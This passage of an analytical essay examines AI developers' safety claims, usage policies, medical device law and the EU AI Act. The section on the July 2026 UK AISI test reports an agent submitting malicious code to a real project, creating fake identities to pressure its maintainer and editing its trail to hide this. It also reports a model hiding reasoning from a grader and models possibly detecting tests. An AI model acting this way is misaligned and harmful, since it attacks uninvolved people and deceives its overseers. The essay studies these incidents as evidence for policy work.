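Refusal tests are worth running because a model that declines prohibited requests helps keep people within the policy. But a developer that claims its model is safe within the policy needs evidence about permitted uses, and refusal tests cover prohibited ones. A similar test of the eye-scanning software would show that it rejects scans from people with type 1 diabetes, but the MHRA would still want to know how often it misses retinopathy in people with type 2. Anthropic's test for mistaken refusals does use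 permitted requests, but it measures whether Claude answers them, so a wrong answer would pass.

Developers also test how well their models perform permitted tasks such as mathematics and programming, and the best models now score very highly. These results are evidence of competence, but they are less useful for judging a particular use. A bank can't learn from a high score on a coding benchmark how often the model will introduce a security flaw into its payment system. A low score also doesn't commit the developer to anything, since the developer can publish it and leave the policy as it is.

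By 2026, system cards covered much more than refusals. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested earlier in the year, described misconduct that Anthropic found during training and internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in one training episode the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic attributed nearly all of the severe incidents to earlier internal versions. It called the final model "greatly improved" but added that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". That qualification concerns how often the model misbehaves, not which uses are permitted, and a customer who follows the usage policy still faces the remaining risk.

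*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that is closer to what a vehicle developer does. In the system card material for its model GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the traffic that its coding agent, Codex, handles inside the company. The test approximates real operating conditions, so it could support a claim about them. But coding inside OpenAI is a small part of what OpenAI's policy permits, and the result may not apply to a law firm or a school.

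### An example with invented figures

A numerical example shows how much depends on these gaps. All of the figures are invented. Suppose a developer reports that its model fails in 0.1% of conversations within the policy, where a failure is an answer or action that harms someone. Suppose also that 90% of conversations are within the policy, and that the other 10% fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then:

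0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%

This is about six times the rate the developer reported. In a million conversations, there would be 900 failures within the policy and 5,000 outside it. If the developer eliminated every failure in permitted use, the total would fall only from 5,900 to 5,000.

The developer's claim would still be true, and it could be useful to a hospital that controls how its staff use the model. But it leaves out about 85% of the failures, which matters to a government that wants to know how much harm the model does. Even a small amount of prohibited use would make the reported figure misleading. If only 2% of conversations broke the policy and the failure rates stayed the same, the overall failure rate would be double the reported one.

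This problem affects operational design domains less because the vehicle has to detect when it is leaving the domain and reach a safe state. The developer therefore has to control most of the risk outside the domain too. An AI developer that quotes only the in-policy rate would need to show that it keeps prohibited use rare, or that the model does little harm when it occurs. Refusal tests can help show this.

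The example so far assumes that the developer measured its 0.1% across everything it permits. Suppose instead that its tests covered only half of the permitted conversations, and that the untested half fails 1% of the time:

| Type of use | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and tested | 45% | 0.1% | 450 |
| Permitted but untested | 45% | 1% | 4,500 |
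| Prohibited | 10% | 5% | 5,000 |
| All uses | 100% | 0.995% | 9,950 |

The model now fails in 0.55% of the conversations that the policy permits, more than five times the reported figure. A device maker would have to test the untested half or exclude it from the intended use, but a usage policy doesn't require an AI developer to do either.

The table also counts every failure equally. A real assessment would weigh severity, as Khlaaf proposes, because one conversation that helped someone make a biological weapon could matter more than all the others combined. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate their testing on some prohibited uses, but that testing doesn't provide the missing evidence about permitted ones.

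### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

So far the failures have come from what people ask a model to do. A test UK AISI ran in July 2026 is a harder case because the model took harmful actions nobody had requested.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents can attack computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving one of the systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

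In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

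#### A permitted task and prohibited conduct

Anthropic allows this kind of task. Its policy permits security testing on systems the user owns or operates, and the institute ran the simulated network. But several of the model's actions match things the policy forbids users to do, such as distributing malicious code and creating fake accounts to mislead people. Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their agents do. That may settle who is responsible for the attack, but it doesn't enable a customer to predict it.

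A comparable failure in a car would be a motorway chauffeur system that left the motorway by itself and drove through a town because the route was shorter. The developer would have to test the system to show that it stays out of towns, because a rule telling owners not to use it there would be no evidence that it does.

The institute had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). It said nobody had been sure that models with alignment training needed such instructions. So experienced testers had relied on an alignment claim whose limits nobody had written down.

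The set-up may partly explain this behavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. But the institute reports that agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

#### Whether clearer limits would have helped

Better instructions might have solved the problem if Mythos 5 had merely misunderstood what was in scope. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the institute, tested this by recreating the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so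 it could do no damage.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers asked it directly after about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they then added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. The researchers point out that a real operator would normally put such a limit in the main instructions, and that the model might treat it differently there.

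The model often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the target had to be part of the exercise. The model thus used a limit on the task as evidence that the limit didn't apply. A model that reasoned this way could break even a very clear rule against attacking third parties while agreeing with it.

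The same researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did so. All of these models were working on the same kind of authorised task, so a usage policy that permits the task can't account for the differences between them.

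#### Test conditions and ordinary use

Anthropic could fairly object that we can learn little from the test about Claude as most people use it. UK AISI makes much the same point, noting that the public can't buy these models in the configuration it tested and that it found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A safety claim about a product with its filters on doesn't have to hold when a tester has removed them.

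This is a reasonable way to limit a claim, but the limit comes from how Anthropic configures and sells the model, not from its usage policy. The limit also needs to be more precise than "ordinary use". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers that it builds into Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale. An invited customer who gives the model internet access may be closer to the test conditions than someone chatting with Fable 5, and would want to know which of the institute's findings apply.

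Other incidents suggest that the problem isn't confined to one test. In a separate assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents from cybersecurity evaluations that another partner had built. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic has also drawn attention to a case outside testing. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

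Korzekwa (2023) had already argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that comparing AI with ordinary products is a mistake, because many proposals to regulate AI fail to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. The July incident gives that view some support, because an intended-use statement covers a product once customers have it, and here the danger arose while a government laboratory was still finding out what the model could do. But device and vehicle developers also have to run their trials safely, so the incident supports stating the conditions of testing at least as much as it supports giving up on stated conditions.

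#### What could limit an alignment claim

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how Claude itself should behave. It is therefore a better guide than the usage policy to what Anthropic wants from Claude, but it can't show how often Claude complies. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that the models the institute tested had gone through alignment training and still didn't do what their developers intended.

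Only tests can show that, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Device trials don't have this problem, because a patient's retina looks the same whether or not the patient is in a study. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models attacked far less often, but their outputs were also much more likely to mention a possible alignment test. Mythos 5's outputs did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models' lower attack rate may reflect better alignment or better detection of tests, and the researchers can't tell how much each contributes. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would on a real network, because its outputs described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs.

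This makes it hard for even a willing developer to gather evidence under the conditions of ordinary use, but a developer can still be specific about what it has tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. The finding is specific about the models, the job, the workplace and the kind of misconduct, so a laboratory that plans to use one of those models for the same job can judge how far to rely on the result, and a bank can see that the study did not test the models for banking work.

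## Health chatbots: when a disclaimer and actual use disagree

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and it can treat software as a device even if the company selling it denies any medical purpose. A clause in a usage policy or a disclaimer in an announcement is only part of the evidence of what the product is for.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, based on OpenAI's own analysis of conversations. That figure includes people planning a workout as well as people worried about a lump, so it doesn't show how many want a diagnosis.

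### How the FDA infers intent

The Code of Federal Regulations defines intended use by objective intent, so the FDA can consider a product's design and distribution as well as its maker's statements. When the agency last revised this rule, in 2021, some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused because a seller could then avoid regulation by leaving out medical claims or adding a false statement such as "not for human use" (Federal Register, 2021).

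Many of the court cases behind this position involve crude evasion. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts, with labels that said "not for human consumption". The judge told the jury to decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information, and the jury convicted. In another case, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The court thought the lack of labels might strengthen the evidence that the sellers intended the gas as a drug.

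A case about surgeons' gloves is closer to an ordinary manufacturer's situation. The company argued that it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures. But its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the court held that they were devices.

A product's name and design can also indicate its intended use. The FDA gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm", a name that implies an effect on the heart. It also mentions a stent, a small tube that holds a passage in the body open, that is sized for a different use from the one its maker states. For software, the agency says it may not review a medical function that the maker has built in but locked. The maker must get any authorisation the function needs before unlocking it. A disclaimer, unlike a lock, leaves the function available to the user.

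The FDA can also consider what a company knows about how people use its product. Before 2021, the rule required a maker that knew of an unapproved use to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA removed that requirement and added protection for device makers that merely know about off-label use.

That protection covers only use by health care providers, and the FDA says it doesn't apply to products that aren't already legally on the market for at least one medical use. A developer whose chatbot has no medical authorisation therefore can't rely on the protection when members of the public ask for diagnoses. To treat the chatbot as a medical device, the FDA would still need to show that the developer intended a medical use, but the developer's knowledge that people ask for diagnoses could be part of the case.

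The company that makes a device may not have developed its underlying model. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, explains that developers do not generally intend foundation models, broad models that others build on, for use as devices. Other companies usually adapt them, sometimes for medical purposes. If a start-up turns a general model into a symptom checker, the start-up's intent matters most. OpenAI, however, makes both ChatGPT Health and its underlying model.

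### The rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives more weight to the maker's description of what a product is for. It defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer writes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in its clinical evaluation. Under its recitals, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a health care setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. In 2012, under the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity was a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose.

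UK law is similar. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or predicting disease. The manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine that purpose.

A disclaimer may therefore help a developer more in Europe than in the United States. But it has to be consistent with the developer's other material, because regulators in all three places can read the advertising. A company makes a medical claim when it advertises a chatbot that "finds out what's wrong with you", even if its terms disclaim diagnosis.

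### The licensed-advice clause

OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025 prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor* quotes Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, as replying that this was "not true" and that the clause was "not a new change to our terms". He added that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

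ChatGPT kept answering medical questions under a policy that seemed to rule out many of the answers. The law firm Baker Donelson told its clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes such terms as a way for developers to shift liability.

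The clause could still affect what businesses built, because a company that offered an automated doctor on top of OpenAI's models would have broken it, and OpenAI could have cut off its access. The wording was much less clear about a person who asked ChatGPT about their own rash. If anyone "provided" advice in that conversation, it was OpenAI or its model, but the policy bound the user.

OpenAI published a revised version on 21 October 2026, which took effect on 20 November. The clause now applies to "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, so it no longer covers a person who asks about their own rash. OpenAI also added a rule that customers may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A separate rule requires human review before a system automates high-stakes medical actions, such as a decision that affects someone's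 safety or access to care.

The new wording fits what people do with ChatGPT much better, but it also makes a difference between OpenAI and its customers more obvious. A start-up can't use OpenAI's models to offer the public tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, yet OpenAI's own health product has no clinician in the conversation. OpenAI can defend this only if ChatGPT Health doesn't give advice that requires a licence, and the policy doesn't define which advice does.

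Anthropic's policy is more specific. Its requirements cover diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results for triage (deciding how urgently they need care), diagnosis or treatment planning. They also cover mental health conditions. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer who has the authority to change the output and holds a licence if the law requires one for that activity. The recipient must also be told that AI produced the advice.

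Anthropic exempts general information from these requirements, along with education on sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise. It also exempts helping someone understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, as long as the model doesn't add a new recommendation. The table applies the three sets of rules to some simple cases.

| Use | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
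|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks about their own rash | Unclear | Outside the clause | Unclear |
| A start-up offers the public a tool that diagnoses rashes, with no clinician | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An app explains a diagnosis that a doctor has already given | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted without review |

Anthropic's policy is unclear about a person who asks Claude about their own rash, because its requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Read literally, the policy would require that person to find a clinician before reading Claude's answer. Anthropic probably has businesses in mind, since the rule is about advice delivered to an individual, but OpenAI's new wording is clearer on this point.

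Anthropic's categories resemble those in device law because both depend on what the output does for a particular patient. Anthropic's categories would be a reasonable starting point for an intended-use statement if the company added evidence of Claude's accuracy.

### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI says it can explain recent test results, help users prepare for appointments, give advice on diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. At launch it was open to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for excluding these places, but medical device law and privacy law are both possible reasons.

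#### The case that it is a wellness product

FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that US law excludes software functions from the definition of a device if they are intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diseases or conditions. Advice on workouts clearly fits this exclusion, and a comparison of insurance plans has no diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. Most commercial mental health apps are marketed as wellness products, without FDA review.

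In January 2026, the FDA also revised its guidance on general wellness products and on clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. The wellness guidance describes low-risk products that the agency does not intend to regulate as devices. It helps OpenAI when users ask about sleep or exercise, but less when they ask about a worrying blood test. The statutory exclusion for decision support doesn't help much either, because it covers recommendations to health care professionals, and ChatGPT Health's users are mostly patients.

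Several features are hard to describe as unrelated to disease. Medical records contain diagnoses. One of OpenAI's sample questions is "How's my cholesterol trending?", and one connected app offers meal ideas for people on GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity.

OpenAI's better argument for these features is that explaining a result is different from diagnosing a disease. A patient who asks what "ferritin" means before an appointment still gets the diagnosis from a doctor. The FDA accepts that some software doesn't meet the definition of a device, even without a specific exclusion, because its maker doesn't intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent anything. OpenAI repeatedly says the product should support medical care, not replace it, and its suggested uses mostly fit that description.

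#### The case that it has a medical purpose

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue the opposite in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. They think OpenAI worded its disclaimer to stay outside the legal definition, and they call the name "Health" misleading for a product that supposedly doesn't diagnose. People will predictably use it to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough. If OpenAI hasn't built guardrails to prevent this, they argue, their absence is a design feature and therefore evidence of intent. They add that the FDA could regulate the product if even one function had a medical purpose.

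The argument from missing guardrails may be too broad. A general chatbot can suggest a diagnosis because it learned from a wide range of text, much as a search engine can find a page about coughs. Neither product's developer had to design anything for that purpose. In the FDA's stent example, by contrast, the maker chose a size that suited the undisclosed use.

The way OpenAI built and tested the product is better evidence of its intended use. OpenAI added a connection to medical records so that answers would reflect the user's own health, and it worked with more than 260 physicians, who gave feedback on the model's outputs over 600,000 times. It also tests the model with HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, such as whether the model tells people to seek care at the right time. These choices show that OpenAI wanted the product to discuss an individual's medical situation well.

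Some of this work is a safety measure and shouldn't count against OpenAI. Similarly, if a company warns health care providers about the risks of an unapproved use of its drug, the FDA doesn't treat the warning as evidence that the company intends that use. Training a chatbot to send someone with chest pain to hospital seems comparable. Training it to interpret lab results is harder to explain as a precaution, because OpenAI advertises that ability as a reason to use the product.

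The name is weaker evidence than Martin and Peile suggest. "Health" is much broader than "CardioCalm", and many exercise and diet apps use it. OpenAI's other marketing is mixed. At an event on OpenAI's forum, one executive, who asked to speak "as a patient", described relying on ChatGPT during treatment for breast cancer. Statements by a company's representatives can show intent, and this one associates the product with a serious disease. But a patient can rely on a chatbot to prepare questions or keep track of appointments without asking it to choose a treatment.

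The court cases don't settle the matter either. The people who sold drugs as incense knew that customers had little other reason to buy them, and the glove maker's only customer used the gloves for medicine. ChatGPT as a whole, by contrast, has many other uses. ChatGPT Health has a much narrower purpose, so evidence of how people use it would be more informative. OpenAI's disclaimer will be difficult to defend if most users upload test results and ask what disease they have, but the wellness argument becomes stronger if most of them ask for recipes.

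On the public evidence, the disclaimer alone doesn't keep ChatGPT Health outside device law. The feature whose legal status is most doubtful is the interpretation of personal test results, and much depends on the answers. Telling a user that a value is below the laboratory's normal range and worth raising with a doctor is close to education, but telling them they have iron-deficiency anaemia and should take a particular dose of iron is doing what a doctor does, regardless of the announcement's wording.

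### What chatbots say when people ask about their health

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 could be prompted to give answers of this second kind, the sort of decision support that would normally come from a regulated device. Both did so readily across a range of medical scenarios. The models are now old, and the study shows what they can be prompted to do, not what their developers intended. But it does show that a general model can perform a medical function without being adapted for medicine.

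Disclaimers in the answers themselves have become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, but just under 1% did in 2025. For models that interpreted medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

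There may be good reasons for the decline in disclaimers. People tend to ignore a warning that appears under every answer, and a model that gives specific advice on when to see a doctor could be safer than one that repeats a standard sentence. The decline still weakens a developer's legal position. A company that relies on its terms to show that its chatbot isn't for medical advice would have a stronger case if the chatbot's answers to medical questions included the same statement.

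### The UK workshop on intended purpose

On 5 February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop where regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives discussed these problems. It was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA works through difficult cases with developers. The workshop report records the delegates' views and is not MHRA policy.

The delegates discussed two real products based on language models. One was Nu, a health coach from the digital health provider Numan, which currently offers it as a wellness tool and not as a medical device. Numan plans to add personalised explanations of blood tests, much like a feature of ChatGPT Health. Delegates thought that Nu might approach the boundary between the two categories once it used or interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it could.

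TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and writes clinical notes, and has declared it a device in the lowest risk class. It is hard to say at what point a note-taking tool starts to support diagnosis. Delegates also worried that clinicians might stop checking the notes as they came to trust them, so human review would become less useful as the software improved.

Context made even simple advice difficult to classify. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but delegates thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They identified verbs that tend to suggest a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe", but agreed that a single word isn't enough to establish one. They also advised against names such as "Clinical Companion" for products without a clinical purpose.

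The wording of the output also mattered to them. "You have this disease" seemed likely to make a product a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" did not, because it left the decision to the user. This distinction is questionable. The report explains that for products aimed at the public, an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis, a category that affects how strictly the MHRA regulates a device. Someone who reads "You may have cancer" is unlikely to be reassured by the "may". A developer could also train a model to add the word without changing anything else.

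The delegates were firmer about disclaimers. They thought that the product's actual functions and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a medical device, and that a maker's stated intent, or a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", was not enough. This goes further than the UK definition, which starts from the manufacturer's own materials. Adopting it would bring the UK closer to the American approach.

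They also wanted makers to build technical limits into their products. A maker could restrict a chatbot to certain topics, switch off diagnostic answers in a non-clinical tool, or have the chatbot direct people to a professional when they describe something serious. Makers should also monitor how people use the product, including through customer reviews, because the public may not notice when a chatbot has gone beyond what its maker has validated.

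The delegates recognised that these limits have a drawback. If a regulated health app refuses a question, the user can ask a general chatbot that has no such restriction. The stricter product then loses customers, and patients get their answers from the chatbot, which has less evidence behind it. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect the regulated products, but it would also take a source of help away from people who can't easily see a doctor, and someone would have to define "medical advice" for a general chatbot.

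A more modest proposal was a "Disqualification Statement". A company whose product was close to the boundary would publish its reasons for thinking that the product isn't a device, and the safeguards that stop it from gradually becoming one. The MHRA would not enforce these statements. Even so, one for ChatGPT Health would be more informative than the present disclaimer, because OpenAI would have to explain how the product avoids giving a diagnosis when a user asks for one.

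### How the FDA might regulate broad medical chatbots

The FDA has found it hard to apply its usual method to generative AI. In a 2024 briefing, it noted that when the limits of a model's output are uncertain, the bounds of the intended use can be hard to confirm. This makes it harder for the agency to decide how risky the device is and which requirements apply. By November 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools spread.

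In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. Under the paper's framework, the agency would consider how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is also considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluation, loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials.

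Licensing chatbots much as doctors are licensed could make it easier to regulate a product with many uses. Examiners test new doctors on a broad sample of skills, and the doctors then practise within a recognised field. A regulator might likewise test a chatbot across general medicine and authorise it for that field, without a separate indication for every disease. The comparison has limits, since a doctor is supervised at first and can lose a licence, while a chatbot can reach millions of people on its first day. If 230 million people each received one answer in a week and 0.1% of the answers were seriously wrong, 230,000 people would get one of those answers.

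Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part risk assessment but insisted that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition. That is a fair point about the limits of the FDA's authority, but it also means that a better evaluation method won't apply to a consumer chatbot unless the FDA first decides that the chatbot's developer intends a medical use.

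## How the EU AI Act treats intended purpose and excluded uses

Under the EU's AI Act, the meaning of intended purpose is a legal question for AI developers because a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is "high-risk". The rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as scoring exams, deciding who can get a loan and sorting CVs for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The EU's medical device rules also use the concept of intended purpose.

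ChatGPT and Claude have no single purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits awkwardly with such tools. If every possible use counted as part of the purpose, every general chatbot would be high-risk. But if only the uses named by the developer counted, a developer could avoid the high-risk rules by not naming any high-risk uses.

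The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

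### How the Act defines purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider is normally the developer, though another company can take over that role. The definition is based on what the provider has written in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

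Article 3(12) doesn't mention usage policies, but a policy might still count as part of the instructions for use, which the Act defines as information for a deployer about a system's intended purpose and "proper use". A rule against screening job applicants fits that description fairly well, because an employer can learn from it that one particular use is improper. But a ban on designing biological weapons gives a deployer almost no information about what the product is for.

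Other definitions in the Act also depend on the intended purpose. "Performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a developer that hasn't said what its system is for can't state its performance in the Act's sense. If a company changes the purpose for which a high-risk system was assessed, the Act treats the change as a "substantial modification". Device law treats a maker's extension of a product's use in much the same way.

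Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". ISO's definition for medical devices mentions only human behaviour. The Act's mention of other systems matters for AI agents because an employer's scheduling agent, for example, might send CVs to a chatbot for ranking without anyone at the company choosing to do so.

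Providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse in their risk management, so they can't remove a use from the risk assessment just by leaving it out of the intended purpose. This duty doesn't apply to other systems, so for the developer of a general chatbot, whether the system is classified as high-risk matters more than how the Act defines misuse.

### Intended tasks and acceptable use policies in the model documentation

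The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the models that power ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also give information to companies that build on their models.

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation for a general-purpose AI model. *Annex XI* (reproduced by Prighter) covers the documentation for the AI Office, and *Annex XII* (on the European Commission's page) covers the documentation for companies that build on the model. Both lists start with the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of AI system it can become part of, followed by "the acceptable use policies applicable".

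This is direct evidence that the lawmakers did not treat a usage policy as a description of what a model is for, since that would have made the first item largely unnecessary. A policy may still have some bearing on purpose, because items listed separately can affect each other.

The annexes also require less detail than an intended-use statement would give. A provider can list "tasks" as broad as translation or programming without saying who uses the model or in what setting. Annex XII requires information about the data used for testing but doesn't list test results, although Article 53 of the Act requires the documentation to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

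The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a form for this documentation. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, although following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The form has separate entries for the acceptable use policy and for intended uses. In the policy entry, the developer links to its policy, attaches a copy or says that it has none.

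The form keeps the two headings from the annexes, but under "intended uses" it lets the developer describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. A developer can therefore fill in this entry with a second list of prohibitions. A company that wanted to build software for hospitals would then learn what it must not build, but not which tasks the developer had designed the model to do.

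### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

A company that builds its own hiring product on a model is the provider of that product from the start. The provider is harder to identify when an employer uses a finished chatbot for hiring.

Under the current text of Article 25, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The deployer then has a provider's duties, including those for technical documentation and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

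The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users define the intended purpose of tools like Copilot and ChatGPT because they determine the specific use. This is a sensible description of how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. The argument works best where the developer has actually excluded high-risk uses from its own intended purpose, because when a deployer changes a system's purpose, Article 25 moves the provider's duties to the deployer only if the system was not already high-risk.

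Once the deployer has become the provider, the original developer no longer counts as the provider of that specific system but must still cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25(2) has specified that this cooperation includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

A developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a usage policy would be a natural place to say so. The exemption seems fair to a developer that never offered its chatbot for hiring and doesn't want to help an employer produce the paperwork. But it also gives developers a reason to exclude high-risk uses even if their models would perform well in them. An employer therefore can't infer from an exclusion that the developer found the model unfit, and it also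 loses its right to information that would help it judge the model's fitness for itself.

The exemption is unclearly drafted. It begins "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph contains the sentence under which the original developer stops being the provider. Read literally, the exemption might therefore leave a developer that had excluded high-risk uses as the provider, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted. The lawmakers probably meant to remove only the duties on cooperation and documentation, since the rest of the exemption mentions only those.

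Many existing policy clauses may not qualify as exclusions. For example, Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to remain accountable for decisions about someone's job. This is a condition on using Claude for such decisions, so a company that meets it could reasonably think Anthropic permits the use.

### The Council's exclusion clause of December 2022

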